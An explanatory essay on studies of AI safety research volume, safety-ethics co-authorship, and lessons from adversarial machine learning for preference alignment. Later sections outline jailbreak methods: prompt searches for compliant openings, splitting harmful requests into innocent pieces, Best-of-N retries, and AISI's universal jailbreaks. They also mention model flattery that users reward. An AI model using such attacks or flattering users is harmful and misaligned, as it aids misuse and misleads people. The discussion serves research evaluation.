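Individual careers and grants cannot show whether many researchers moved into work on severe risks, because the people who are easiest to trace are also the most prominent. Two recent studies examined the literature as a whole. One sorted papers by subject, and the other mapped co-authorship. Both found broad patterns, but neither tracked whether researchers moved from one subject to another.

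### Sorting 69,290 abstracts

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, collected the main-track papers of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Seven were leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and three, including FAccT, were on ethics and society. This gave them 69,290 papers with a usable abstract. That was too many to read, so they used language models to sort them in two stages.

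In the first stage, a cheap model sorted papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. Uncertain cases had to go into safety or ethics, so that few relevant papers would be lost early. In the second stage, a model with much longer instructions reread the 8,374 papers in those two classes. It discarded papers that treated safety or ethics only as a side note, and recorded the subject, methods and evidence of the rest. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

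Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences also grew, so the ethics share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. The ethics share did fall, to 4.2 per cent, at the seven conferences outside the ethics field.

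Another count, published on the forum LessWrong as *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, shows a similar rise at the three largest machine learning conferences, from 9 of 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. Both counts used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and almost the same four classes, so they could share the same mistakes, which weakens the confirmation. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research data project at Georgetown University, covers a much wider range of publications and puts safety at only about 2 per cent of all AI research.

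### Few papers on control or deception

Both counts list each safety paper under one main subject. The table shows the largest subjects and four small ones directly about severe risks.

| Main subject | Silva and Oduro: ten conferences, 2020–2025 | LessWrong count: three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (what happens inside a model) | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 422 | 286 |
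| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| All safety papers, including other subjects | 2,182 | 2,328 |

The last four subjects account for 28 papers (1.3 per cent of safety papers) in Silva and Oduro's count and 101 (4.3 per cent) in the LessWrong count. Later papers may explain part of the difference, since 43 per cent of the LessWrong papers date from 2026. In both counts, very few papers at these conferences are mainly about the risks that Silva and Oduro describe as the field's public justification.

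However, the count of 28 leaves out other papers that matter for severe risks. Scalable oversight, for example, addresses a central worry about loss of control. Some researchers study interpretability because they hope to detect deception by reading a model's internal state, and others because they are curious about neural networks. Counting every oversight and interpretability paper would raise the share from 1.3 to 41 per cent. The right figure lies somewhere between, and finding it would require knowing the purpose of each interpretability paper.

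Much of the remaining work descends from two of the earlier booms. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which for this count mostly means attacks on language models, account for a quarter of the safety papers, and alignment training for another 18 per cent. Growth was also uneven. Agent foundations, the abstract theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, although the number of papers rose from about six to about eight. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew much faster, mostly in subjects where a paper can report a score.

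Silva and Oduro found that 93.8 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5 per cent of ethics papers. About 1 per cent of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5 per cent in ethics, and 0.8 per cent used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8 per cent. These figures support the idea that machine learning researchers absorbed safety by turning it into problems they could already score. But the comparison with ethics exaggerates this, because ethics includes 313 papers on philosophical foundations, where there is often nothing to measure. A figure for ordinary machine learning papers would be a better comparison, and it would probably be close to the one for safety.

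### What the definitions leave out

Silva and Oduro told the models to define safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one in their frameworks for deciding when a risk requires action.

The definition excludes most of the research from the boom in adversarial examples. It counts attacks on language models as safety but attacks on image classifiers as reliability, so a paper on a defence from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would not be among the 2,182 papers, even if its introduction mentioned security. The low starting count of 34 papers therefore doesn't show that few people at these conferences were working on robustness in 2020.

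Much of the boom in preference research is probably missing from the counts too. A paper belongs in the safety class only if safety is at least as important as its other goals. By this test, a paper that proposes a variant of DPO and reports a higher win rate, with no mention of harm, is a general machine learning paper. The 398 papers on alignment training are those that were presented as safety work. Even those may not all be about preferences, because Silva and Oduro list alignment training under the heading "Capability Control & Unlearning", and unlearning means making a model forget something.

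Fairness is easier to find in the data because it was already a subject within ethics. Silva and Oduro classified 1,778 papers under fairness and discrimination, 42 per cent of all ethics papers, and that share hardly changed over the six years. But only 67 papers were mainly about algorithmic and bias audits, which examine actual systems.

These exclusions are defensible, and Silva and Oduro explain them openly. But because of them, nobody can use the study to compare the sizes of the three booms or to say what share of preference research has a safety motive. Finding that share would require counting all the preference papers, then identifying those motivated by safety.

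### How reliable is the label for motive?

The judgement about whether safety is a real goal or a side note is also the least reliable one in the study. Silva and Oduro tested it by giving a sample of papers to a second model, made by Google, with the same instructions. The two models agreed on 85 per cent of papers, which sounds good until one allows for chance. Cohen's κ does this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

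Here p_o is the share of papers on which the models agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each model used each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Both models accepted most papers, so they would have agreed on about 72 per cent of them by chance alone. κ is therefore (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46, which is usually called moderate.

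κ can be harsh when one label is much more common than the other, and a measure that handles this case better gave 0.79. One of the two researchers also read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about motive, and sided with the study's own model in 29. So the label is usable for a trend as steep as this one. It would be a poor basis for small differences between subjects, and in any case it records only what an abstract presents as the goal. A researcher who is privately worried about catastrophe may write an abstract about accuracy, and Gilmer and colleagues found plenty of authors who did something like the reverse.

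### Race and the scope of safety

Silva and Oduro built the dataset to test an argument about race. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who holds that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, AI safety repeats this when it treats threats to everyone as catastrophes and harm to Black people as mere bias. They argue that anti-Black racism has itself been catastrophic, and that no field can claim to protect humanity while ignoring it.

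Only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because the definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. Firmer evidence comes from the 254 papers in either class that deal substantially with race, because the model recorded their wording separately from their class. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others include studies of toxic-text filters that are meant to make models safer but harm speakers of African American English by working badly for them.

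This is good evidence that the two subjects are largely separate in published research, but much weaker evidence about why. Silva and Oduro attribute the separation to the intellectual roots of the safety movement. Their finding about the 28 papers suggests an additional explanation. Safety papers at these conferences rarely deal with catastrophe either, and reviewers who prefer a benchmark to a study of people would leave out both.

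### Two camps, and many people in both

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether safety researchers and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

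Roytburg and Miller define safety much more broadly than Silva and Oduro do, including general work on robustness and explanation. When Silva and Oduro matched the two datasets, their own safety class contained only 27 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. They had put most of the others in reliability or general machine learning. On ethics, the two studies agreed on 81 per cent of papers. The broader definition captures more of the adversarial examples boom, but it also counts people as "safety authors" who may never have thought about severe risks.

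Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations take place within one camp. To calculate this, they took authors with at least two papers in the collection and linked any two who had written a paper together. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent were to another safety author. For ethics authors the figure was 68.2 per cent.

The study's own table of authors suggests a less clear division between safety and ethics. Among the 4,564 people with two or more papers, 27 per cent had written only about safety and 22 per cent only about ethics. The other 51 per cent were mixed.

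The three percentages for collaboration are exactly consistent if the network contains only safety authors and ethics authors. Suppose there are 100 links between the two groups. Then 73.5 per cent implies about 277 links between safety authors, and 68.2 per cent implies about 214 between ethics authors. That makes 591 links in all, of which 491, or 83.1 per cent, are within a group. Since this leaves no links for a third group, Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the people who had worked on both subjects or to have assigned each of them to one side, and in both cases the result hides them.

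Random pairing in a two-camp network of this shape would put about 51 per cent of links within a camp, so 83.1 per cent is still a large excess. The method itself produces some of that excess, because the papers that create the links also determine the researchers' labels. A paper with eight authors creates 28 links and makes all eight more likely to get the same label. Some separation would therefore appear even if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to subject.

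The 51 per cent figure for the mixed group is probably too high as an estimate of people who seriously worked on both safety and ethics. The label depends on which keywords a paper matches, and the safety list includes "testing" and "validation", while the ethics list includes "transparency" and "copyright". One incidental word can therefore put an author in the mixed group. In a trial, the keywords had false positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The language model then removed irrelevant papers, but the division into safety, ethics and mixed still relied on the keywords.

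### Bridges between the camps

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the table behind this claim covers authors rather than papers. They found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1 per cent of these chains passed through the 5 per cent of authors with the most collaborators.

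They also repeated the calculation after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, and the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Heavily connected people lie on most short routes between any two groups in a network like this one. The difference of 1.7 points is statistically significant but too small to be strong evidence that a few people hold the two fields together.

Distances in the co-authorship network suggest a modest separation between safety and ethics researchers. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But two ethics authors were within five steps even less often, at 15.0 per cent, so ethics researchers are sparsely connected to everyone in the network, including each other.

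*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what papers discuss and found a sharper divide. It covered 3,555 papers, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints from safety laboratories. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' ideas. The model placed 95.4 per cent in a category the researchers call disengagement, and only 59 papers seriously tried to connect the fields. Most papers in any specialism ignore the neighbouring one, so the 95.4 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison, which the study does not supply. It is still consistent with the co-authorship results, because people can evidently write with somebody from the other camp without discussing what the camps disagree about.

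### Following the same people over time

Neither of the main studies can show whether researchers moved towards severe risks. Silva and Oduro counted papers without tracking who wrote them, so the rise from 34 papers to 1,282 could come from established researchers who changed subject, from new students, or from people who kept doing the same work and began to call it safety. Roytburg and Miller tracked authors but gave each one a single label for all six years. Someone who left fairness for safety in 2023 therefore looks the same as someone who went the other way or worked on both throughout.

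The LessWrong count gives some indirect evidence of where the growth in safety papers came from. Its compilers searched the papers for links to a list of known safety organisations and funders. They found such a link for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. Even allowing for the roughly 10 per cent of affiliations that they think they missed, most of the growth came from outside the established safety community. That could mean that the community had won new researchers over to its concerns, or that ordinary machine learning researchers had taken up the label. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who had argued about AI risk for twelve years, supports the second explanation, recalling that most of those who took up alignment when it became popular were not seriously engaged with the risk of extinction. Neither one person's memory nor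 paper counts can settle the question.

A better test would begin with researchers chosen for what they did before severe risks became a popular subject. One could take everyone who had published several robustness papers by 2020 and measure the share of their later work that deals with severe risks. Because interest rose across the whole field, the test also needs a comparison group, such as researchers who had worked on ordinary image classification. If s is the average share of an author's papers on severe risks, R the robustness group and C the comparison group, the quantity of interest is

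$$M = \big(s^{R}_{\text{after}} - s^{R}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(s^{C}_{\text{after}} - s^{C}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

To take a hypothetical example, if the share rose from 1 to 6 per cent in the robustness group and from 1 to 4 per cent in the comparison group, M would be 2 percentage points. The other 3 points of the robustness group's rise would have happened without any background in robustness. Even M might reflect the kind of person who chose robustness, rather than the effect of working on it.

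No study seems to have done this for severe risks, but Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, used much of the same design to answer a different question. Jurgens identified 4,181 researchers who had specialised in language processing between 2015 and 2020 and compared where they published before and after the rise of large language models. Their share of papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points. Jurgens found that this was mostly because researchers had begun sending the same kind of work to different conferences, and less because they had changed topics. A count of papers by conference would have missed that distinction, which is also the one that matters for safety.

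Jurgens dropped 1,222 otherwise eligible researchers who published nothing on the subject after 2020. A study of severe risks that used this design would need to keep such researchers. It should find people who joined a company's safety team and stopped publishing, and Jurgens's rule would exclude some of them.

Other work comes close without answering the question. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, measured authors' mobility, among other things, across 106,622 papers in five subfields, but safety was not one of them. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 hand-picked safety papers, found that a small group of people with several affiliations connects much of the network. Most of them had changed institutions in mid-career, often between universities and companies, but that is different from changing subject. *Mapping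 Research Trajectories* (2022) traces changes of topic. Its examples include machine learning researchers who follow popular topics and image recognition specialists who rarely move to unrelated areas. If image specialists in general behave this way, few of the people who spent years on altered photographs will have moved far, but the study offers this only as an observation and names two researchers as examples.

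Roytburg and Miller have released their filtered papers and code, which provide some of the necessary data. Researchers could use the papers' dates to separate authors who moved from one subject to the other from those who worked on both all along. But the collection begins in 2020, six years after the boom in adversarial examples began and four years after the one in fairness, so it would miss anyone who had moved by then.

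## What the earlier booms predict for preference alignment

Nobody has tracked where the researchers went, so forecasts about preference alignment rely mainly on the history of the two earlier booms. The argument from precedent has two premises:

1. Preference alignment resembles the earlier booms in the way that matters, because researchers again turned a worry into a score.
2. The earlier booms produced thousands of papers but little progress on the worry.

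If both claims are true, preference alignment should also produce many papers and little progress. The people who argue this most forcefully come from research on adversarial examples, and they are mostly thinking about one part of alignment, keeping a model's good behaviour intact when somebody attacks it.

### Carlini's warning

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini told alignment researchers to treat his field as a cautionary tale. Its researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very limited progress" on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. He had once been fairly optimistic, because the trend in record scores on CIFAR-10 up to 2020 suggested they would reach about 90 per cent by the time he spoke, but progress had instead slowed almost to a halt.

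Checking a defence for images should have been easy. An attack uses the same procedure as training, so anyone who can train a classifier can also attack it, whereas security engineers have to hunt for bugs in ordinary software one by one. Yet Carlini still showed an audience a broken defence that a leading security conference had published that year. The classifier got 92 per cent of unaltered images right, and the paper's own attack raised this to 100 per cent on the images he tried. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was clearly faulty. When Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

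Defences are much harder to test on language models than on image classifiers. An automatic attack would need a function that equals 1 whenever an answer explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and nobody can write one. Researchers instead search for prompts that make the model likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is how". If the search fails, a different prompt may still work. Carlini therefore feared that defences would fail again, as they had for images, but that this time nobody could tell which ones had failed. He advised his audience to avoid any problem that has adversarial examples as a subproblem.

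Carlini later made the case in more detail with Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026). They argue that the field's new problems are less clearly defined than the old ones, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Unlearning, for instance, used to mean removing the influence of one training example, and exact methods exist for that. With language models, researchers want to remove all information about bioweapons from a model but keep what it has learned about virology, and nobody can precisely define the boundary between the two.

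Jailbreak evaluations have similar problems. The attacker may type anything, so counting every harmful output as a success would include cases where the prompt asks the model to repeat a harmful text. Automated attacks work better than human ones against image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find the most effective attacks on language models. Defenders can also get a misleading score without cheating if they filter a model's answers with a classifier similar to the one that judges the test. The two classifiers will agree almost perfectly, including on the harmful answers that both miss.

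### Attackers and accidents

Carlini needs only one precedent to argue that a field that cannot solve an easy problem will not solve a harder one that contains it. This is a strong reason to doubt that researchers can ensure no prompt ever gets a model to explain bomb-making. It is a weaker reason to doubt progress on the rest of preference alignment, because a model that invents fewer facts in ordinary use has improved even if an attacker can still trick it.

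Carlini studies attackers because they reveal the worst case. He argues that if someone trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, the model will not do it by chance either. That is right, but an attacker's success does not show that the model would fail by chance. Image classifiers that fail under designed changes mostly withstand random changes of the same size. Similarly, a successful jailbreak shows that people can misuse a model, but not how often it misbehaves unprompted. The difference between deliberate and chance failures shrinks when training itself searches for errors in a learned reward.

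### Two critiques that point in opposite directions

Researchers who study attacks tend to want more precise objectives. Rando and colleagues recommend formal sub-problems like the norm-bounded one, and others in the area have asked for simpler, reproducible and more measurable goals. Critics of fairness research drew nearly the opposite lesson. Selbst and colleagues thought the fairness formulas had left out the courts and employers that make a decision fair or unfair.

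Both can be right, because failing a formal test means more for some problems than for others. Resistance to tiny changes is close to a necessary condition for robustness, so failing the toy problem is evidence that a model is not robust, although passing it is not evidence that the model is. Missing a fairness criterion does not establish that a tool is unfair, because no imperfect tool can satisfy all the criteria when base rates differ between groups.

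The win rate is more like a fairness criterion. A model can do what people intend without a high win rate, because it can lose comparisons for giving short answers or correcting a user's mistake. The fairness critique therefore applies to most papers on preference training. The call for sharper objectives applies better to jailbreaks, where researchers at least agree on some answers a model should never give.

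Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for studying attacks, to expose real vulnerabilities or to understand the science, and ask authors to state which one they have. Researchers can show that a deployed chatbot gives dangerous advice without an exact definition of harm, but they need one to claim a better defence, because otherwise nobody can compare it with the last one.

### How much two precedents can show

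Two cases are a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much they should count. If someone starts with no idea how often such fields fail, and then sees n fields fail out of n, the probability that the next one fails is

$$P(\text{next fails}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The rule gives a probability of 1/2 with no precedents and 3/4 with two. But it treats the cases as independent, and adversarial examples and fairness were not. They shared conferences, reviewers and a period in which machine learning grew so fast that almost any subject would have gained papers. If the overlap means they should count as one case, the probability drops to 2/3.

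The choice of precedents also matters. Image recognition and machine translation were benchmark problems too, and their scores rose alongside products that people use every day, so they should count as evidence on whether benchmarks lead to real progress. A defender of the argument can reply that recognizing images and translating are abilities, and that a score is usually closer to the goal for an ability than for a harm. That seems fair, but the argument then depends on the difference between abilities and harms, and much of preference alignment involves both.

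Preference alignment resembles the adversarial examples boom partly because jailbreak research is counted in both. Jailbreak research continues the work on adversarial examples, with many of the same methods and some of the same people, including Carlini and Tramèr. When a jailbreak defence fails the way image defences did, researchers in the same field are repeating their habits. That is weak evidence about DPO or reward models, which other researchers developed for other purposes.

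The second premise is also too broad. Fairness research proved that a court cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and it made audits possible, even if most benchmark papers helped nobody. Preference training has already reduced some of the failings that motivated it, such as made-up information in GPT-3's output, so the first boom can no longer repeat exactly.

### Companies that pay for failures

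Defences for CIFAR-10 classifiers did not protect any product. COMPAS was in use, but its errors mostly harmed defendants rather than its developer. Language models are also in use, and a company whose chatbot helps someone make a weapon can expect bad publicity, lawsuits and new regulation. The company therefore has a reason to fix the problem whether or not the fix is publishable.

The best evidence that this matters comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reports finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But the effort required had risen. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes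 with a publicly known technique, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new attack, or about 40 times as much effort.

Both systems failed Carlini's worst-case standard. But a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may stop an amateur altogether. Image classifiers never gained comparable protection, and the standard attack on them still runs automatically. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack. They call this progress against average attacks, and say resistance to the worst ones has barely improved.

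The comparison involves only two systems, and preference training does not explain all of the difference between them. The companies had improved their safety training, but they had also added separate models that monitor conversations and had got faster at finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. AISI also points out that a compliant answer may be wrong, or useless to a novice.

Progress was uneven in a way that fits the incentive explanation. AISI found that basic, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and protection was usually much weaker outside biological misuse. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered most. Biological misuse may also be easier to block, because fewer legitimate users need the same answers.

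If incentives are the main cause, progress should be slowest on failings that do a company little harm. Flattery is a likely example, since users often prefer it.

### Is text easier to defend?

After Carlini's talk, a question from the alignment researcher Adam Gleave raised the point that some people expect text to be easier to defend than images, because text consists of separate symbols while pixels vary continuously. Carlini agreed that this might help a lot. An image can have a million adjustable values, while a prompt may have a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand tokens (words and word fragments).

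Even with fewer dimensions, an exhaustive search is impossible. A thousand-token prompt can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, more than the roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a CIFAR-10 image that the usual budget allows, because the budget limits how much each pixel can change, while a prompt can contain any tokens.

Carlini's main reservation was about testing. He said he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. A language model defence might therefore work without its developers being able to prove it.

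Rando and colleagues discuss another reason for optimism, which is that a chatbot can refuse to give instructions for explosives in every context, whereas an image classifier has to label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. They respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers. A developer then has to block useful chemistry answers or accept some risk, and no definition of harm settles which to choose.

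### Four predictions

The argument from precedent is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. It suggests four predictions, each of which evidence could contradict.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Scores stall well below the maximum, as on CIFAR-10 | The best models approach the top of the scale |
| Published defences fail when other people test them | Most defences keep roughly their reported robustness |
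| Papers keep appearing after leading researchers leave | The number of papers falls sharply within a few years |
| Few authors move to research on severe risks | They move more often than comparable researchers in other subjects |

### Scores that rise too easily

The prediction about scores has mostly failed, because preference benchmarks tend to become too easy. RewardBench lasted about a year. Its replacement, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses new questions from real users and has reward models pick one good answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25 per cent instead of 50. At first, the leading reward models scored below 40 per cent on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In an updated ranking, the top model scored 66.3 per cent on these and 84.1 per cent overall. It scored 96.7 per cent on safety, where it had to recognise whether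 a model should help or refuse, so the category closest to the original worry has little room left for improvement.

A reward model's high score did not guarantee that it would train a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues also used reward models to train language models, and found that results could be much worse when the two came from different model families. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest score might therefore choose badly.

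These results differ from the slowdown on CIFAR-10, where the record is still well below human performance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated if the best models are too close to tell apart, and saturated if their scores are also near the ceiling. Stagnation means that researchers are stuck, but saturation can mean that they have solved the problem, if the benchmark measured the right thing. A forecast of a "plateau" that doesn't specify which kind is hard to prove wrong, because either would confirm it.

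Saturation is also common outside safety. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks on subjects such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge, and rated 29 as highly saturated. The share was 43 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent among those more than five years old, though the effect of age was not statistically significant in this comparison. Their index is

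$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, which happens when the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. They replace the number of questions with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating, so RewardBench 2's 1,865 questions count as 43. The gap between the first and fifth models in its updated ranking was 4.6 points, which gives a high index of about 0.73. With all 1,865 questions, the index is practically zero. When they checked the effect of this change, only 18 per cent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although the ranking of benchmarks remained similar. The index also takes the best score so far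 as the ceiling, so it cannot be used to tell a solved problem from one on which progress has stalled. The safest reading is that many benchmarks stop separating the best models, whatever their subject.

### Defences on re-evaluation

The prediction about defences has been largely accurate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested published language-model defences and reports that most failed against more than 90 per cent of attacks, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

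But such percentages are only as reliable as the judge that decides which answers are harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They kept answers that an automated judge flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437 harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other automated judges did little better on average than a coin toss.

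The result understates how well judges would do on a full set of answers, because the sample left out every answer that the original judge had considered safe. Most of those were plain refusals or irrelevant text, which are easy to classify. The labellers were also generous to attackers, counting an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work.

Some attacks exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it. Best-of-N makes random changes to a prompt, tries again up to 10,000 times, and succeeds if the judge flags any answer. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N tries is

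$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the chance of at least one false flag is 63 per cent after 1,000 tries and over 99.99 per cent after 10,000. An attack can therefore appear to succeed against a model that never says anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If the reported rate is 80 per cent and the precision is 50 per cent, the corrected rate is 40 per cent.

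During the first boom, weak tests made defences look better than they were. These errors make attacks look better, so some defences may work better than the percentages suggest. Carlini expected evaluation to be the hard part, and that has held up, but researchers can now underestimate defences as well as overestimate them.

AI may reduce the work involved in some of this checking. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could break real published defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent. The two models scored similarly on simplified exercises (75 and 79 per cent), so the newer model's advantage was in dealing with researchers' actual code. An agent that attacks an image classifier can tell at once whether it has succeeded, but one that attempts jailbreaks would still need a reliable way to judge whether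 the output is harmful.

### Papers and people

Research on adversarial examples has continued after some of its best-known figures, such as Mądry, turned their attention elsewhere. In August 2026, almost a year after Carlini stopped updating his list of papers, Waseda University's continuation of it listed 226 new ones, close to its monthly average. This only partly supports the prediction, because Carlini and Rando, who both now work at Anthropic, are still writing about attacks.

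Preference alignment may not follow the same course as the earlier booms. Much of the attention in 2025 and 2026 went to training models on problems whose answers a program can check, and many researchers can switch to that without learning a new field. Papers on new variants of DPO could therefore become rarer even though nobody has solved the original problem. A falling count would contradict the prediction drawn from the earlier booms, but it would fit the broader idea that researchers work on whatever they can score.

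The available data cannot show how many preference alignment researchers have moved to work on severe risks. It is also early to ask, since a doctoral student who started on DPO in 2023 may only now be choosing a next subject.
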